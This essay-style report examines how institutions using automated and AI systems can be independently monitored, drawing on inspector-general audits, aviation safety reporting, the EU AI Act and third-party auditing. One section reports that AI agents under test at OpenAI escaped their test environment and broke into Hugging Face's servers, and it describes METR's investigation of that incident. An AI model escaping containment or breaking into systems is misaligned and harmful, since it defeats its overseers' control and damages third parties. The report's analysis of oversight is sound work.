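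The Social Security telephone audit shows where this can fail. Senator Warren requested it in July 2025, and the agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, had also asked for a review. The inspector general's office published its report in December, finding the agency's figures accurate. The Washington Post's *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (2026) reports that the auditors had planned to include the "total wait time" for callers to reach an employee, which averaged between 46 minutes and more than two hours in 2025. According to the document's revision history, someone deleted this information from a draft after the agency had reviewed it. The newspaper does not report who deleted it or why.

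Neither the agency nor the inspector general's office answered the newspaper's questions about the report. The agency had publicly welcomed the audit, but Bisignano later told staff that the inspector general had wasted taxpayers' money by looking into the statistics at all, according to a recording.

The deletion did not remove the underlying data, because the SSA Office of the Inspector General still published the hold and callback waits for each month. Weighting them by the year's shares of callers who held (28%) and who received a callback (72%) gives, for the best and worst months,

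September 2025: 0.28 × 19 + 0.72 × 62 = about 50 minutes

January 2025: 0.28 × 100 + 0.72 × 152 = about 137 minutes

This is close to the range in the draft. But few readers will do the calculation, and the audit's summary includes only the much lower speed of answer.

The advocacy group Social Security Works, in *Trump is Illegally Undermining Oversight of His Social Security Sabotage* (2026), called the change "a clear violation of the IG's independence". The evidence doesn't quite establish that, because US auditing standards require auditors to seek an agency's views on their findings, and the agency may have made a fair point, such as that waiting for a callback is less of a burden than waiting on hold. But it may also have applied pressure. Two people told The Washington Post that the acting inspector general, Michelle Anderson, met Bisignano regularly, gave him information about her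 work and wanted to stay on good terms with him.

The public could tell these explanations apart if auditors had to publish every change an agency requested and how they responded to it. The Pentagon's inspector general did something like this when it published the Joint Staff's objections and suggested wording along with its own evaluation.

### Dismissals and budgets

Inspectors general depend on politicians for their jobs and funding. President Trump fired the inspectors general of 19 agencies soon after he returned to office. A federal court ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate them, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *U.S. Government Inspectors General Systematically Losing Independence Under Trump*. The White House maintains that the Constitution lets a president dismiss inspectors general for any reason.

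Inspectors general's offices lost 16.6% of their staff between January 2025 and early 2026, compared with 12% for the rest of the civil service, according to a Washington Post analysis. The office at AmeriCorps, the national volunteering agency, had two auditors left. Three people told the newspaper that during the hiring freeze, acting inspectors general had to ask the heads of the agencies they monitor for permission to hire. The government's personnel office says it later set up a committee of inspectors general so that they no longer needed that permission.

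A legal right to see records has also not always secured access to them. The inspector general for homeland security told Congress that the department had withheld records from investigations, and Pentagon officials refused to give the Defense Department's own watchdog access to their progress tracker.

The administration's budget office accuses inspectors general of "corrupt, partisan behavior" and wants them to return to rooting out fraud and waste. Dan Fisher, a former official at the watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, has argued that the inspector general system was broken long before Trump. These offices still produce evidence that nobody else could, such as the telephone audit's count of calls that ended without service. The think tank CBPP (2025) found that few inspectors general had published investigations of alleged misconduct in the administration's first nine months. A count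 of published reports can't show whether there was little misconduct or little investigation.

### How aviation separates reporting from punishment

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same approach and narrowly cleared the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

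The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a system for reporting near misses. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. Its analysts can phone a reporter with questions before they remove names and other identifying details from the file. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually avoids a penalty.

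The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System but never sees who filed each report. The system is independent because NASA controls the raw records, an arrangement that would last only as long as the FAA kept funding it. NASA removes names to keep reports confidential, so nobody can later match a report to other records of the same event. Since reporting is mostly voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how often near misses occur.

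A confidential channel run by another body would suit staff who work with automated systems and see them fail. It would have given Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who questioned Robodebt, somewhere to go outside her own department. It might attract fewer reports than aviation's channel does, though, because pilots who report a confusing approach are protecting themselves as well as passengers, while benefits clerks are unlikely to suffer from the errors they report.

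Accident investigators rely less on goodwill. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA, can demand records and publishes its own conclusions, but it can't fine anyone or write rules. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts to its investigations because they know the aircraft best, but the board alone decides what caused the crash. The law also requires flight recorders, so an airline can't choose not to record the data. This system works well for events that everybody notices, but nobody will investigate a wrongly stopped benefit unless someone first finds out that stopping it was a mistake.

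### People who record harm from outside

Outsiders can keep data on outcomes, but the deploying institution holds the record of when AI was used. Airwars, for example, needs no permission to record a death or publish it. It could identify Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi and get a copy of the military's letter of condolence from his family, but it depended on Central Command to learn whether software had chosen the target.

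An outside group can gain some access through the courts. The New York Times obtained Pentagon casualty assessments by suing for them, and Airwars has since studied them. That took years and depended on a US freedom of information law that covers the military.

Members of the public can also report problems with software directly. *Mechanisms for Aggregated Individual Reporting Should be Established for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a channel for each deployed system through which anyone who interacts with the system could report a bad experience. Whoever runs the channel would combine the reports over time to evaluate the system. The paper argues that individual reports can reveal problems testers hadn't thought of and give the public some say in how companies run AI.

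Such a channel mainly collects reports from people who know that something went wrong. Suppose a benefits office's software insults 1,000 people and pays another 1,000 slightly too little. Fifty of the first group report the insult, but only two of the second group notice and report the underpayment. The reports then make insults look 25 times as common as underpayments. Al-Rawi, who never interacted with Maven, could not have used such a channel.

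Governments run similar systems for drugs and medical devices. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) propose extending them to AI. The designers of such a system must decide which events to cover, what details to include, who must report, by when, who receives the information, and what penalties or protections apply. Gailmard and colleagues would at first require reporting only for a narrow set of severe events and keep it voluntary for the rest. They warn that a broad or vague duty could discourage people from taking part or overwhelm the regulator with poor reports.

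This is sensible for the severe events, but an insurer has little reason to volunteer that it wrongly cancelled 1,000 claims and kept the money. Reports of smaller harms have to come from someone who suffers them, such as the hospitals.

### What EU law requires and exempts

The EU's AI Act puts the duty to monitor mainly on the developer. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The data can come from the institutions that use the system or from other sources. The provider must also write a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documents that regulators can demand.

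Having the developer do the monitoring moves it away from the deploying institution but doesn't make it independent. The developer chooses what to measure, pays for the work, holds the results and wants to keep its customers. The data also have to let the developer judge whether the system still complies with the Act, which is a narrower purpose than finding harm.

These duties would not cover several cases from the earlier sections. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would require nothing of an army that used software like Lavender. It covers some police software, but the duty in Article 72 excludes "sensitive operational data" held by police. A force has good reason to withhold the location of an undercover camera, but if it also treated the result of every facial recognition search as sensitive, the developer could not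 learn how many searches had led to a wrongful arrest.

High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and the institutions that use them must keep these logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is too short when someone disputes a benefit decision. If an appeal took two years, as it can in the United States, the agency could lawfully delete the log long before the hearing.

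The most independent part of the scheme is the requirement that providers report serious incidents to a public authority. But this duty begins only once the provider has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, so no one has to report harm that can't be linked to the system.

These duties were due to take effect in August 2026 for systems that decide on public benefits or assist the police. The amendment reported by The National Law Review postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Until then, comparable records will depend on voluntary effort or national law.

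### The access METR had at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine what the agents had done. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

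The three worked at OpenAI's offices over six days and concentrated on one week in July, according to the report's opening statement, which the research blog beSpacific (2026) reprinted. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR told readers that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where METR noted it. This assurance helps readers distinguish a trivial redaction from one that changes the findings, though it can cover only what OpenAI had let the investigators see.

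A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of air accident investigators, with a law to compel it if companies refused. METR itself wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators can use logs to see what the agents did, but to find out why, they would want to run the same model again with one condition changed.

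OpenAI let critics in and allowed them to publish an unflattering account within two months, which few armies or welfare agencies have done. But nobody could have forced OpenAI to agree to this.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

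The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three fear that what OpenAI said about the dismissals has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

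OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. An employee can break a company's legitimate secrecy rules while doing useful safety work. Whichever account is right, staff who don't know which conversations with an outside evaluator could get them fired will probably tell the evaluator less. A written agreement could list what staff may share with the evaluator and protect anyone who keeps to it. It would also make a real breach easier to prove.

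### Who chooses the auditor

Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Six companies, including OpenAI, agreed in a voluntary accord with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors may start work before they have agreed standards to check against.

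An auditor hired by a company has a reason to please it, because the company also decides whether to rehire the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors falsely reported far fewer plants as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution.

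Auditing an AI company is harder than measuring smoke, and few firms have the skills to do it. If only three auditors were qualified, random assignment would often give a company the same one again. Paying auditors from a common fund would still help, because the company couldn't punish an unfavorable report by withholding the fee. But even a fully independent audit of a developer's safety controls would not show whether a customer's software had wrongly cancelled someone's claim.

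### Logging the software's part in each decision

Suppose a benefits office is about to let software decide 100,000 claims a year. The people funding the purchase have the most influence before it starts running, so the law or contract that authorises the software should also require the monitoring.

The software should make an entry for every claim it handles, like the insurer's short use record, with a note of what staff then did. The entry should be automatic, because busy staff will forget to tick a box and some may choose not to. Storing the entries costs very little. Changing the case file to include the entry's number costs more, but it lets a tribunal trace a stopped payment back to the software.

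Logs can be kept secret to meet the objection from armies and police forces that such entries would reveal their methods. If Central Command had kept a classified note of what Maven flagged on the night al-Rawi died, a spokesperson could have said whether Maven flagged the car without explaining how the software works. In a criminal case the defence may need more than that, and a judge can decide how much to disclose.

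### Collecting outcomes where people already go

A woman who loses her housing benefit may never write to the office that stopped it, but she may well ask the city's homelessness service for help. That service can add a question to its intake form about whether a benefit has recently stopped, and record the claim number. She doesn't need to know that software was involved, because the monitor can look that up in the log. If the service sees 5,000 people a year and the question takes a minute, asking it takes about 83 hours of staff time a year. Tribunals, hospitals and debt advisers could do the same. Because these other services collect the reports, the benefits office can't reduce the number of recorded cases by making its own complaint form longer.

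The woman may not want the benefits office to know where she has been asking for help. The service should therefore get her permission and send the claim number and the type of harm only to the monitor. Some people will refuse and others will never seek help, so the resulting count is a minimum. Claimants should still disclose more to a body with no power over them than to the office that pays them, just as pilots would rather report to NASA than to the FAA.

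### Keeping copies outside the institution

An institution that controls the only copy of a record can withdraw it. In spring 2025 the watchdog for Afghan reconstruction removed a 2021 report on support for gender equality from its website, during a government-wide effort to delete references to diversity. When Social Security removed its callback times that June, The Washington Post (2025) could link to a copy of the old page that the Internet Archive had saved on 25 May. The Archive could save that page because it was public, but nobody outside an agency saves its case files.

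The benefits office could send the monitor a copy of its logs and outcome data each night. Storing the copy costs little, but the monitor would have to protect a second collection of private files, which gives hackers a second place to attack.

For the most sensitive files, the office can deposit a fingerprint instead of a copy. A program turns each file into a short code, and changing a single letter in the file produces a different code. The monitor stores only the codes, and nobody can practically reconstruct a file from its code if the contents are too unpredictable to guess. If the office later alters a file, its code no longer matches. A fingerprint can't restore a deleted file or show that a record was false when someone first wrote it. An encrypted copy makes deleted files recoverable if a court holds the key. If a nightly deposit doesn't arrive, the monitor should ask the next morning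 why it is missing.

### Settling definitions before launch

Before the software starts, the office should publish what it will count as a wrong decision, which decisions go into the denominator, and how it will treat cases it corrects before a hearing. This takes some meetings and little money, and people can also see in advance which data nobody plans to collect. Senator Warren asked for the median time callers waited to reach a Social Security employee, and the auditors couldn't supply it because the agency had no information on it.

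When a definition changes, the office should be required to publish figures under the old and new definitions side by side for a year, so that readers can see how much of any fall comes from the change. A ban on changes would preserve errors such as Social Security's overcount of automated calls, which the agency was right to correct.

A fixed measure is also easier to game, because managers know exactly what to improve. Social Security, for example, would gain nothing from steering more callers to callbacks if it also had to publish the total time those callers took to reach an employee. If an institution can improve a measure by making people worse off, that measure should appear next to one that tracks the harm.

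### Paying for random audits in advance

Each year the monitor should draw 300 of the office's decisions at random and work out the right answer for each. If the monitor finds no errors, the error rate is probably below about 1%. At two hours per file and $60 an hour, the review costs $36,000, or 36 cents for each of the 100,000 decisions.

If the office would rather spend the money on answering the phone, it should also consider the cost of discovering errors late. Michigan's wrong fraud findings cost it about $41 million in repayments and a settlement, more than a thousand times the annual cost of this audit.

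The monitor's funding should cover several years and be in its account before launch. Otherwise the deploying office can cut the audit in the first year it has bad results to hide, or when budgets are tight. The council that coordinates federal inspectors general, for example, must now get political appointees to approve its funding every quarter, so they can end its work at short notice. A legislature can still take back money it has set aside, but it would usually have to do so in public.

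Staff might take extra care over files they expect the monitor to read. To prevent this, the monitor should choose the sample after staff have made the decisions, from a list that the office can no longer change.

### Inspecting when reports suddenly fall

Suppose the office receives an average of 40 reports of harm a month. If people report independently and nothing has changed, chance alone should produce a month with 27 or fewer reports about 2% of the time, or once in four years. The monitor can inspect whenever reports fall to that level. If the office makes more decisions, the threshold has to rise. With twice as many decisions and the same rate of harm, the average should be 80, and 40 reports would be alarmingly low.

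The inspection can be small. The monitor checks that the complaint form still works, asks whether staff have received new instructions, and reviews 100 recent decisions. This takes about a week, and sometimes the monitor will find nothing wrong.

Managers may object that they are under suspicion for having improved the service. If it has improved, the review of decisions is their best evidence, because the fall in reports can't prove it. A slow decline in reports is harder to catch than a sudden drop, so the monitor should also compare each month with the same calendar month before launch. Otherwise it could miss an office that discourages one more person from reporting each month.

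The monitor can also test the reporting system directly. If the office's senior management agrees, the monitor could have volunteers file ten complaints a month about invented cases, without telling the staff who handle them, and count how many appear in the records. If all ten appear while real complaints fall, the staff are still recording what they receive, and the monitor should find out whether fewer people are being harmed or fewer of those harmed are complaining.
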